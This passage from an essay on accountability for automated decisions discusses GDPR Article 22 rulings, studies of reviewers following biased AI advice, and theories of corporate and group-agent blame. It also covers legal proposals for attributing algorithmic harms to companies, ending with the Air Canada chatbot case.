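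A company may automate such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidance that European data protection authorities adopted in its final form in 2018, a company cannot avoid the article just by having an employee click to approve each decision. Human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and must come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The guidance does not specify how much time a reviewer needs or rule out penalties for disagreeing with the system.

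The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to Uber in April 2023. Uber had closed the accounts of several drivers after its software detected signs of fraud, which ended their work on the platform. A lower court had accepted in 2021 that people made these decisions, because two members of Uber's risk team had to agree on each one. The appeal court disagreed. It thought the employees' involvement was little more than symbolic, because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge they had, or that anyone had spoken to the drivers. Uber maintained that the decisions were based on human review.

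The second reviewer therefore added nothing, since neither reviewer could be shown to have a basis for disagreeing with the software. The ruling also sensibly puts the burden on Uber, because a driver cannot know who looked at the file or for how long, and Uber can keep records of both.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice decided a case in which the automated step and the human one took place at different companies. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, calculates scores that estimate how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused her, a woman asked SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions.

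The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had noted that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. Without this ruling, both companies could have avoided responsibility, because SCHUFA could have said that it made no decision and the lender could have said that it did not know how the score was calculated.

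In the SCHUFA ruling, the court considered how the lender's employees use a score in practice, rather than what their job titles allow them to do. The ruling may well apply beyond credit. An employer that nearly always rejects applicants whom a supplier's software rates "low" draws strongly on the rating, even if its recruiters are free in theory to ignore it. However, the court did not say how often a lender must follow the score for the ruling to apply, and a lender that departs from it in a third of cases would be much harder to classify.

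### Reviewers who follow bad advice

Reviewers who have time, information and authority may still follow the software when it is wrong. Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington tested this in 2025 by asking 528 people to choose between job applicants for 16 occupations. The applicants were equally qualified, and their names and memberships signalled their race. Without AI advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose applicants of each race at about the same rate. When a simulated AI favoured one race, they chose applicants of that race up to 90% of the time.

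Participants were sometimes swayed even when they thought the advice was poor. They were not professional recruiters and nobody's job was at stake, so the figure may not apply to a personnel department. But unlike many real reviewers, they had no quota to meet and nothing to lose by disagreeing.

Experience helps reviewers resist wrong AI suggestions, but even experts still make many errors. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system, though some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

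Evidence is more mixed on whether people feel less responsible when they work with AI. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* argues that they do. It describes a study in which people who trusted a self-driving car more were less likely to stay alert enough to take over. Respondents generally accepted that they were responsible for the car, but how much they felt in control did not significantly affect whether they intended to intervene.

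Nils Köbis and colleagues measured behaviour instead of feelings in a much larger project, published in *Nature* in 2025. In one task, participants earned more by reporting higher die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only 12–16% asked for full honesty when they delegated the reporting to a machine by setting a goal, which could range from accuracy to profit. Setting a vague goal seems to let people profit from a lie without telling it themselves. However, these participants gave instructions, so they resemble managers who set a system's goal more than employees who check its output.

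By contrast, Oliver Kirchkamp and Christina Strobel found in 2019 that people who shared a decision about money with a machine felt and acted much like people who shared it with another person. Sharing a decision may weaken people's sense of responsibility whether the partner is a human or a machine.

Feeling less responsible does not make a reviewer less responsible, just as carelessness does not excuse a driver. The experiments matter mainly because they help managers foresee reviewers' mistakes. If a company knows how often people follow bad advice but still relies on a reviewer to catch a system's errors, it can foresee that the reviewer will miss many of them.

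### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued in 2019 that in a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the crew made errors that stalled the plane. Much of the blame fell on the pilots. Elish points out that automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand, and then returned control to them when flying was hardest.

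The monitor in the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg was less innocent. US investigators concluded that the monitor had been watching a phone, and named this as the probable cause of the crash. They also found that Uber had supervised its monitors poorly and had no adequate means of keeping them alert. Only the monitor faced charges, which shows that a person can deserve some of the blame and still carry other people's share. The monitor pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

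Company reviewers can easily become crumple zones, because their names are on the decisions. The letter refusing Van Terheyden's claim carried the signature of a Cigna doctor, not of the people who wrote the list. An employee who approves hundreds of an AI agent's payments a day is exposed to blame in the same way. The Cigna doctors had some power to act, since they knew how long they had spent on each claim, but the managers who designed the process also knew this and had much more power to change the process.

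### Explaining the output

Schmidt thinks the most important information a reviewer often lacks is why the system made its recommendation. A recruiter who receives only a recommendation to reject a Black woman cannot tell whether it reflects bias. If the system explains that it counted her race and gender against her, a recruiter who rejects her anyway knows what that decision means and can be blamed for it.

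Kevin Baum, Susanne Mantel, Eva Schmidt and Timo Speith developed this argument in 2022, focusing on cases in which the reviewer disagrees with the system. Suppose a recruiter thinks an applicant is suitable but the system recommends rejection. The recommendation may reflect something the recruiter missed, or it may be biased. Without an explanation, the recruiter has no good basis for choosing whether to follow or overrule it, and so does not meet the knowledge condition. Baum and colleagues conclude that the best explanations would give the kind of reasons people give each other, such as that the applicant lacks a required licence, instead of a list of numerical weights.

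In practice, a biased system's explanation is more likely to mention a gap in employment than the applicant's race, and a recruiter looking at a single file has no reason to find that suspicious. The explanation may also misdescribe how the system calculated its result, which would leave the recruiter more confident but no better informed.

Explanations can even make over-reliance worse. In experiments by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in 2021, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. The same year, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people think before relying on the AI, for example by deciding for themselves before seeing its suggestion. In their experiment with 199 participants, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but participants liked the most effective ones least. A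 company that chooses its review software by asking staff what they prefer may therefore end up with a less effective design.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, object that explanations can also misdirect blame. They draw on philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that blame is a response to the reasons behind someone's conduct. Software that gives reasons seems to act on them, so people may blame it and overlook its developers.

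People affected by a decision may also be blamed for it. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that its system would have approved the loan if their income had been £3,000 higher. This makes it sound as though the applicant had control over the outcome and failed to use it. But few people can raise their income at will, and the lender could change its rule before the applicant reapplies. Lima and colleagues worry that companies could exploit this impression of control to escape responsibility. They prefer models simple enough for people to understand directly, backed by binding regulation.

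Their argument is partly a prediction. The experiments they cite show that people blame AI systems for harm, but not all of those systems gave explanations, so it is uncertain how much an explanation adds to that blame. The objection also doesn't give companies a reason to withhold explanations. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled in the case of a woman refused a mobile phone contract on the basis of an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how her data had been used, and that a complex formula was not enough. She needed this account to contest the decision, regardless of who was to blame for it.

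### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that supporters of explainable AI tend to neglect the psychological and social side of working with a system. They favour "meaningful human control", which considers the people and software as a whole. Santoni de Sio and the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for it in 2018. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises their own responsibility for its effects.

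Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. A payment system could run unattended and still meet both if it reliably stopped fraud and let honest customers through, and if someone who understood its weaknesses had set it up and accepted responsibility for it. Having a reviewer click through 600 refusals a day would not help it meet either condition.

Tracking raises the question of whose reasons count. PxDx responded very well to Cigna's wish to save money but did not respond to the facts of van Terheyden's illness, because nobody opened the file that contained them. If tracking is to protect patients, the relevant reasons have to include medical ones, and a company cannot be left to choose them alone.

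The tracing condition is easy to satisfy at Cigna, where Muney understood the list and defended it. It is harder to satisfy with a learning system that nobody fully understands. A company can improve matters by training its managers and giving one of them the power to stop the system, but naming a manager as responsible does not make that manager understand it. In Schmidt's recruitment case, a recruiter at the end of the process would satisfy the condition only if the recruiter or someone else involved understood that the system might treat Black women differently and had a way to check.

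## Can the company itself be to blame?

In Schmidt's recruitment case, a company rejects an applicant because of her race and gender, yet everyone who works there may have a good excuse. Some philosophers would blame the company itself, and not as shorthand for blaming its managers. They think a company can make its own decisions and deserve blame for them.

### Decisions that belong to the company

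In the simplest sense, an agent has beliefs about how things are, goals for how they should be, and the ability to act on both. Someone who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes to get it is an agent. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) argues that a well-organised company is an agent too. Philosophers call an organisation that meets this definition a group agent.

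List argues that if nobody can explain something's behaviour well without treating it as an agent, that is a reason to think it really is one, though a better theory could overturn this conclusion. Economists, for example, explain a firm's behaviour by treating the firm as an agent that pursues profit. Many groups do not meet this standard. Treating all the pedestrians on a street as one agent explains nothing, and workers on strike may share an aim without forming a new agent.

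A company's judgement can differ from its directors' judgements, so a doubter would be wrong to reply that "the company believes its tests were adequate" only means that the directors believe it. Suppose three directors are considering a hiring system, and the company's rule is to deploy it if and only if the tests were adequate and the risk is tolerable. The directors vote on each question separately.

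| | Were the tests adequate? | Is the risk tolerable? | Would this director deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

Each question passes, so the company deploys the system, although only director A would have done so. This kind of outcome is not rare. Of the 64 ways three directors can answer two yes-or-no questions, 16 lead to deployment, and in 6 of those only one director would have chosen to deploy.

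A direct vote on deployment would have stopped the system. But the company would then have accepted that the tests were adequate and the risk tolerable, while refusing to deploy the system as its own rule required. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. A company that wants consistent reasons for its decisions cannot always follow the majority on every question.

With a third question, the company can even do something that none of its directors would do. Suppose it also asks whether rejected applicants can get mistakes corrected, and deploys the system if all three answers are yes. If each director says no to a different question, every question still gets a yes by two votes to one, so the company deploys the system. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue from such cases that a group's judgements can depend on its members' judgements without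 matching them question by question.

Da Silva notes that each voter in this position can cite their own votes to deny responsibility. That excuse is weaker than it sounds in a small boardroom, because once directors B and C see the result, they can form a majority to reopen the decision. They may be to blame if they keep quiet. The excuse is better in a large company where the testing team answers one question, the legal team answers the other, and neither learns of the other's doubts.

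### What a company needs to deserve blame

Being an agent is not enough to deserve blame, since a cat is an agent too. Piovarchy (2023), in *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility*, sets out the three conditions that List and Pettit require for a group agent to be responsible:

1. It faces a choice in which it could do something right or wrong.
2. It has the understanding and the access to evidence that it needs to judge its options morally.
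3. It has the control it needs to choose between them.

Piovarchy applies them to Volkswagen, which broke emissions laws. The extra pollution harmed other people, so the choice mattered morally. The company understood that harm and knew the law, and nobody forced it to cheat.

The second condition is the most demanding, because it requires moral judgement as well as information. List points out that well-organised companies have compliance departments and ethics committees that judge what the company may do. Other people can therefore challenge the company with moral reasons and get reasons in return. Pettit calls such a company "conversable". List argues that it doesn't matter if only the company's staff understand the reasons, as long as the company as a whole responds to them. An ethics committee that can write reports but never stop a product would therefore not be enough.

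### What is left after blaming individuals

Pettit's main argument for blaming companies draws on the case of the Herald of Free Enterprise, a passenger ferry that capsized off Belgium in 1987 and killed almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the ferry company was sloppy "from top to bottom". Yet nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to fit the disaster. Pettit argues that such a shortfall in responsibility is always likely if people blame only individuals, in part because employees may be "blamelessly ignorant" of how their work affects what the company does.

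*Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?* (Bhargava and Velasquez, 2019) argues that this reasoning wrongly assumes a bad event creates an amount of responsibility that somebody then has to bear. The paper also rejects Pettit's worry that people could set up companies to do harm for which none of them would be fully to blame, on the grounds that anyone who founded a company for that purpose would be to blame for doing so.

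Their first point is correct but limited. List agrees that it would make no sense to blame a hurricane just to fill a gap, but a hurricane makes no decisions. A deficit gives people a reason to ask whether a company meets the three conditions, even though it can't show that the company does.

### Companies that rely on opaque systems

If a company relies on an opaque learning system, whether it meets the conditions depends on which decision people blame it for. It usually meets them for the decision to deploy the system, because it knows that hiring affects people's lives, can test the system, and can refuse to use it. Skipping the tests would not excuse the company, because List's version of the knowledge condition requires only "reasonable access" to the information.

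The conditions are much harder to meet for a particular rejection. At Schmidt's company, no person judged the application, and the software could not judge whether the rejection was wrong. Since the tests and the certificate had shown no bias, the company seems to have the same excuse as its managers.

A company may still know more than any of its members. Suppose the complaints team has 30 letters from Black women whose applications were rejected, and the data team knows that the training records contained few Black women. Neither fact alone would alarm anyone, but the company had access to both and could have combined them. Blaming the company makes sense here even if both teams did their jobs properly, although an executive who should have connected the two facts may be to blame too. Blaming the company does not make sense in Schmidt's case, where nobody in the company had any warning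 signs.

Some companies are set up so that certain reasons cannot affect their decisions. Piovarchy imagines a firm called ACME whose constitution forbids it to sacrifice profit for the environment. ACME poisons a village's water and could not have treated the harm as a reason to stop. List and Pettit's conditions seem to excuse ACME because it lacked the relevant control, but Piovarchy thinks it is to blame because of how it makes decisions. On this "attributionist" theory, a company deserves blame if its actions reflect an objectionable judgement about what matters, even if it could not have judged otherwise.

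A defender of the control condition could instead blame the people who wrote ACME's constitution. Piovarchy replies that the villagers are angry about the poisoning, not about some earlier failure to design a better company.

Under attributionism, a lender is to blame if it chooses a model on cost and default rates alone, because it treats unfairness as no reason to choose differently. A company that merely cannot see inside its model is less to blame. Failing to detect a bias is different from judging that the bias doesn't matter, and a company that pays for serious tests has shown that it thinks the bias does matter. So more of the careless companies are to blame under attributionism than under List and Pettit's theory, but a careful company can still be excused for a bias it failed to detect.

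### AI systems on the model of companies

List thinks society's experience with companies can help it deal with AI. Both companies and AI systems can act on goals without being individual humans. List suggests that a group agent is a kind of AI system that runs on people instead of electronics, which is close to Davies's view of corporations. If a company can be responsible for what it does, a machine could be too, provided it could make moral judgements, had the necessary information and controlled its choices. In 2021, List did not think existing systems met these conditions.

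Calderonio rejects the comparison between the makers of a highly autonomous system and the parents of an adult, but List accepts it. The makers must still take care before releasing the system, and List doubts that unpredictability alone would excuse them.

List makes two proposals for "high-stakes settings", which society would have to define. First, regulators should let powerful organisations operate in these settings only if their structures make them fit to be held responsible. Regulators could also require them to have enough money or insurance to pay compensation. Second, autonomous AI systems should be allowed in these settings only if they are themselves fit to be held responsible, or if their legal representatives take on full responsibility.

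Engineers could try to build moral judgement into a system by programming in constraints or by training it on examples of good decisions. List expects constraints to be easier to check and training to come closer to human judgement. If neither method produces a responsible agent, List suggests strict liability, which would make owners or operators pay for any harm even if they were not at fault, so a company could not avoid paying by blaming the algorithm.

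In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, Da Silva rejects both parts of the rule for AI. Requiring moral AI could keep useful systems off the market. A medical tool might greatly reduce wrong diagnoses without being able to judge right and wrong, and regulators could monitor it and withdraw it if it became dangerous. Da Silva also describes AI that can reason at all as largely a concept. That description is outdated now that AI agents plan and carry out long tasks, but an agent can plan well without being a fitting target for blame.

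Da Silva objects that strict liability makes people pay in full for harms that, by assumption, they are not fully responsible for. Suppose doctors misdiagnose 400 of every 10,000 patients and are negligent in 100 of those cases, while a new tool misdiagnoses only 200. At £50,000 a case, the doctors would owe £5 million for their negligence. A developer who had to pay for every error would owe £10 million, although its tool harmed half as many people as the doctors did. Da Silva suggests no-fault insurance for medical AI, which would compensate patients without holding anyone liable.

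It is also hard to say who should accept liability. A developer may lose contact with a tool that keeps changing after its sale, and a hospital may not notice every change. This objection is weaker for a company that uses a hiring system, since the company chose the system, sets its limits and keeps the savings. Da Silva thinks the most plausible version of strict liability would hold companies responsible for what they produce. But the reason for holding them liable would then be ordinary corporate responsibility, and the comparison between companies and AI would add nothing to the argument.

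Bhargava and Velasquez think the comparison fails because companies act through people and AI systems don't. In their example, a racist programmer builds a system that approves mortgages, and it goes on discriminating after he gives up his racist beliefs. They argue that a racist company, by contrast, would change if everyone in it gave up such beliefs, because its members would start to remove its racist policies.

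Delegating decisions to learning systems makes companies more like AI in this respect. If a lender's staff gave up their prejudices but kept using a model trained on their old decisions, the lender would go on refusing the same people. The staff could replace the model, but they would first have to discover what it was doing.

### The case against blaming companies

Bhargava and Velasquez also doubt that a company can be to blame, even if it has beliefs and goals. They say that if the members who carried out a wrong are responsible for it, the company could not have done otherwise, like a person whose brain is controlled by an evil neuroscientist. If no member is responsible, it has yet to be shown that the company did it, even if it seems to have.

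The comparison with the neuroscientist doesn't fit the three directors. None of them forced a decision on the company, and the company's rule produced a result that two of them opposed. The second point is a fair challenge, but Schmidt's company can hardly deny rejecting the applicant, because it had authorised the system to reject people on its behalf. This doesn't settle whether the company deserves blame for the rejection.

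Other sceptics think only people can be guilty. Piovarchy discusses an argument by the philosopher Thompson that blame aims to make wrongdoers feel guilt and care about their victims. A company can accept the statement "we broke a rule", apologise and pay. But Thompson argues that a company can have attitudes only towards such statements, never towards people, so it cannot care about the woman it rejected. If so, it is more like a psychopath, whom society has to manage but perhaps cannot blame.

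One reply is that caring might mean valuing something and acting accordingly. A company that buys safety equipment for its workers, even though this reduces its long-term profit, would then care about them in some sense. Piovarchy's own reply is that even psychopaths can judge that another person's pain is no reason to stop. A company can make that kind of judgement too, and on an attributionist theory this is enough for blame. Blaming the company may still leave victims dissatisfied, since many of them want someone to feel sorry.

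There is also the practical objection that punishing a company can miss the wrongdoers and hurt innocent people. Suppose a court fines a company with 500 million shares £50 million, or 10p a share. A director who pushed through an untested system and owns 10,000 shares loses £1,000, perhaps much less than their bonus for cutting costs. A pension saver with the same number of shares also loses £1,000, and a cleaner may lose their job.

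Pettit sees some benefit in this, because shareholders who stand to lose money have a reason to watch the board more closely. The legal scholar John Hasnas, whom Bhargava and Velasquez quote, accepts that collective punishment can work but calls it unjust. The injustice is greatest for the cleaner. If the company had saved £50 million by skipping tests, its shareholders would only be giving back money it should not have gained, but the cleaner may have gained nothing from the saving.

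These objections apply more strongly to some punishments than to blame. People can condemn a company without fining it, and a company that compensates its victims is not necessarily being punished. People can also blame a company and still blame its managers. List says that individuals remain responsible if they knowingly carried out the company's decision, authorised it or designed the organisation that made it. List also reports a suggestion to penalise individuals by barring those guilty of misconduct from working in their profession.

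Mihaela Constantinescu and Muel Kaptein have argued since 2015 that individual and corporate responsibility can reinforce each other. In a 2025 paper on organisations that use language models, they argue that these models worsen the problem of many hands, and that responsibility depends on how people, organisations and models interact, as well as on the role of each.

Suppose a bank gives its staff a language model that drafts replies to complaints. An employee stops checking the drafts carefully and finishes sooner. The bank notices the speed and raises everyone's quota, so other employees stop checking too. The bank is more to blame than it would be if only one employee had been careless, because it rewarded the carelessness and spread it. The first employee may also be more to blame if he saw what was happening and told nobody.

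### Companies with human and AI members

Companies may come to depend on AI agents in many roles that people used to fill. In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, an essay from Oxford, Storrs-Fox asks whether groups made up of people and AI agents can still be to blame. The essay begins with Britain's infected blood scandal, in which the National Health Service gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products. Many individuals made mistakes, but each person's share of the blame might be small, and Storrs-Fox thinks only the British state may be fully to blame.

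According to Storrs-Fox, an organisation like the health service can understand right and wrong because its human members can. Replacing some of them with AI agents does not remove that understanding, since the remaining people can supply it. But an organisation is to blame for an action only if it could apply its moral understanding to that action. Storrs-Fox concludes that a group of people and AI agents can do this only if the people play a suitable part in bringing the action about.

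This condition could excuse the companies that have automated the most. If a system discards applications and no recruiter sees them, no person's moral understanding seems to affect any single rejection, so the company may not be to blame, however bad the rejections are. It may also be hard to hold its employees responsible, since Vallor and Vierkant argue that people inside such systems rarely hold the roles that would make them answerable to the people harmed.

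It would be perverse if a company could escape blame by removing people from its decisions. One answer is to blame the company for removing them, but this works only if doing so was careless. Another is to prevent the situation from arising. Storrs-Fox wants regulators and company leaders to put people in the right places, and wants AI agents, as far as possible, to act only as members of groups that include people. The essay does not specify which places are right, though a recruiter who approves a rejection every two seconds is presumably not in one of them.

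Storrs-Fox objects to blaming the company's human members as a group, without its AI agents, because those people may not form a group agent. A firm's left-handed employees, for example, have no goals or decisions as a group, and replacing all their right-handed colleagues with AI agents would not give them any. If the company's decisions depend on both its people and its AI agents, the mixed group may be the only agent that made them.

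### Taking responsibility without being at fault

If neither the company nor anyone in it is to blame, somebody may still have to take responsibility. In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) argues that this duty falls on the computing professionals who develop a system, even if they do not deserve blame for the harm it does. Otherwise they could accept praise when the system works well but disown the system when it doesn't.

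Goetze discusses four other ways to close the responsibility gap: imposing legal liability, inventing a new theory of responsibility, blaming the machine, and enforcing professional standards. Goetze considers all four arbitrary workarounds that don't solve the underlying problem. Blaming a machine is pointless because it cannot feel bad, just as it was pointless for the Persian king Xerxes to have the sea whipped for bad weather.

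Goetze argues that people can have duties because of what another person or thing did, if they have a special connection with that person or thing. Goetze calls this connection moral entanglement. It explains why parents may owe amends for what a well-supervised child did. Developers have a similar connection with an autonomous system, because it is a product of their own agency. Kiener reaches a similar conclusion but starts from a person's earlier obligation to guard against the harm.

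In a large company, developers often can't do much for the people harmed. An engineer at the supplier may be able to correct the model but cannot offer a rejected applicant an interview, as the deployer can. The deployer is also closely connected to the system, because it chose the system and lets it speak to applicants on the company's behalf. Goetze's reasoning therefore plausibly extends to the company.

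In Schmidt's case, the company could tell the applicant what had happened, reconsider her application and search its records for others like it. It could do all this without admitting that anyone was at fault. A cautious company may still hesitate, because an apology or a record of earlier mistakes could help an applicant who sues.

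## How the law attributes an automated decision to a company

An applicant can sue the company that rejected her without proving that it can feel guilt or care about her. Courts have long treated companies as persons that can own property, make contracts and owe damages. But a company has no body or mind of its own, so courts need a rule for deciding which events count as the company's acts. Most existing rules do this by identifying a human being who did the act.

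### Three routes to a company

The law can first attribute a decision to a company through an employee. Under the US doctrine of respondeat superior ("let the master answer"), a company is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. This is a form of vicarious liability, which holds one party responsible for what another does on its behalf. According to Diamantis, US courts treat employees' thoughts as well as their acts as the company's own, even if an employee was disobeying orders, as long as the employee partly meant to benefit the company. In Britain and Canada, a wrong by someone senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind" is the company's own wrong, while a junior employee's wrong makes it vicariously liable, according to Petrin (2026) in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*.

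The second route is negligence. The third is strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness but covers only what the law lists, such as defective products and unusually dangerous activities.

| Route | What the victim must usually prove | If no employee made the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's act and state of mind | An employee did the wrong, with any intention or knowledge the law requires | Usually fails |
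| Negligence | Someone failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the harm | Can succeed if the company tested or supervised the system badly |
| Strict liability | The harm came from a source the law lists, such as a defective product | Can succeed, but seldom covers decisions about applicants or borrowers |

Suppose a loan officer refuses mortgages to Black applicants on purpose. The law treats the officer's act and purpose as the lender's, so the applicants can sue the lender for intentional discrimination. The lender then replaces its officers with a learning system trained on their decisions, and the system refuses the same people because of where they live. No officer made these refusals and nobody now at the lender wants to discriminate, so a court has no employee's purpose to attribute to the lender, and a claim of intentional discrimination is likely to fail.

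Adding up what several employees know does not help in the lender's case. In a 1987 case about a bank's duty to report cash withdrawals, a US appeal court held that if three employees each knew part of the reporting rules, the bank knew all the rules. Few other courts have followed that ruling, according to Diamantis, and none of the lender's employees had even part of a purpose that could be combined.

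The applicants could instead argue that the system has a disparate impact, which does not require proof of a discriminatory purpose, but the lender might defend the system as a business necessity. Mills reports that an executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases lower priority, so the agencies are now less likely to take up such a claim.

Petrin thinks that cases in which nobody can be held legally responsible are "likely rare", because lawyers can usually trace a harm to a failure in design, testing, warning or supervision. He accepts two exceptions. In one, everyone took reasonable care and nobody could have foreseen the harm, as at Schmidt's company. In the other, the law requires an intention or knowledge that no person had, as at the lender. Even then, he adds, there is a gap only if the victim cannot sue for negligence instead.

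### Diamantis's three proposals

Diamantis has proposed several ways to hold companies responsible in such cases. The first, in *The Extended Corporate Mind*, deals with the missing state of mind. It draws on the philosophical thesis that a mind includes any system that helps enough with thinking. On this view, a calculator or a file of addresses can be part of a person's mind, and an algorithm can be part of a company's.

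He concludes on the Oxford Law Blogs that the law should treat a company that uses algorithms in employees' roles as having the same state of mind as a company whose employees behave in the same way. Suppose two lenders each refuse 40% of Black applicants and 20% of white applicants with similar finances, but one employs loan officers and the other uses a learning system. If a court would infer from that pattern that the first lender meant to discriminate, it should infer the same about the second.

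The rule removes the legal advantage of automating without requiring anyone to decide whether software has intentions, but it is only as reliable as the inference drawn from the pattern. With human loan officers, a court can also read their emails and question them, which may show that a suspicious pattern was innocent, or the reverse. With a learning system, it would have to rely more on tests, such as rerunning the same applications with different addresses.

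The second proposal addresses the requirement, in most liability, that the defendant did something. A company that has automated its lending can say that none of its people refused the loan. In *Algorithms Acting Badly*, Diamantis suggests that a company acts through an algorithm when it controls the algorithm and claims substantial benefits from it, which he calls the beneficial-control account. The signs of control are that the company designed the algorithm, monitors it, and can modify, override and shut it down. All of these were true of Uber and the car that killed Elaine Herzberg, and Uber stood to gain from the car's success, so on this account Uber was driving the car.

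Diamantis argues in *Who Pays for AI Injury?* that both conditions are necessary, because liability would be unfair to a company that never sought to benefit from the algorithm and would achieve little against one that could not fix it. Meeting them does not establish fault. A court that found Uber had killed Herzberg through its car would still have to decide whether Uber had been reckless or careless, which is why Diamantis denies that his proposal amounts to strict liability.

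The third proposal covers both the act and the liability that follows. Diamantis (2022), in *Employed Algorithms*, uses the same two tests, substantial control and substantial benefit, to decide whether a company "employs" an algorithm. If it does, the company would be liable for the algorithm's harms as if a human employee had caused them. Victims and prosecutors could then use the rules that courts already apply to employees.

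Those rules still require the employee to have done wrong. In the lender's case, somebody would have to decide what the algorithm intended. The first proposal was meant to solve that problem, so the third may need the first. Petrin similarly questions whether an algorithm could meet the legal elements of a wrong, and how to tell when it had acted outside its job. Under existing law, only people and legal entities can be agents for this purpose, and he sees no sign that courts or legislatures want to change that. A year after proposing the employed algorithm, Diamantis (2023) set out criteria in *Vicarious Liability for AI* for any model of vicarious liability for algorithms and found that most available models failed them.

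### Systems bought from a supplier

Many companies use systems they did not build, which makes it harder to determine who controls those systems. Diamantis tests the beneficial-control account on the factory robot that killed Wanda Holbrook. Her employer, the car-parts maker Ventra Ionia, clearly benefited from the robot. But Ventra apparently had not designed the robot, and Diamantis could not establish whether the company could modify, override or shut it down. If Ventra could do none of these, then under the beneficial-control account it did not kill Holbrook through the robot.

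Her husband could then bring a claim against the company that designed the robot, or any company that had the power to monitor, update and stop it. If no company had that power, Diamantis would return to the ordinary route and blame the Ventra Ionia employee who approved a robot without such safeguards. That last claim would face another obstacle, because workers' compensation laws in the United States usually prevent families from suing an employer over an accident at work.

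For a hiring system, the test is more likely to identify two responsible companies than none. The employer can overrule or stop the system and saves on wages, while the supplier can change the model and earns fees. Diamantis acknowledges that several companies may control or benefit from one algorithm in different ways, and that courts would have to spend a lot of time and money working out whose control was "substantial". The account includes no rule for dividing damages between the companies.

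A test based on control might also reward a company for giving up control. An employer whose contract bars it from changing or inspecting the supplier's model shows fewer signs of control than one that insisted on access, so it may be less exposed to liability even though it has been less careful. A court could avoid this by treating the power to stop using a system as sufficient control. That seems right for software that decides about applicants, since an employer that switches off its hiring system can always go back to having people read applications.

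In US employment law, the question is whether the supplier is the employer's agent, as in the Workday case. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, argues that because the statute doesn't define "agent", the word has its common-law meaning. At common law, an agent must be subject to the control of whoever it acts for. A supplier that runs the same model for thousands of customers, none of whom can alter it, does not easily fit that description.

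A broader solution would be to presume that everyone involved is liable. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, suggest that each party should have to prove that it owed the victim no duty of care. They would also allow partial liability for partial duties. An employer that notices a disparity but cannot change the model would have a duty to report it, and the supplier would have a duty to fix it. This suits cases where knowledge is divided much better than searching for the one company in control. Custers and colleagues admit that their approach could discourage innovation and would leave courts to work out many of the details.

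### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The site's chatbot wrote that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, even if they had already travelled. The chatbot also linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt bought tickets at the ordinary price and applied for a partial refund within a week. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused the refund.

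Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean, in his own words, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The airline never explained its argument. The argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a person, because employers are ordinarily liable for what their staff carelessly tell customers.

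Rivers held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. The airline had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, although the idea that a company is responsible for everything on its website sounds like strict liability. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. The airline provided no information about what kind of chatbot it was. The decision therefore does not settle whether a company would be liable if it had checked its chatbot thoroughly and still misled a customer. It is also a small-claims decision, which other courts do not have to follow.

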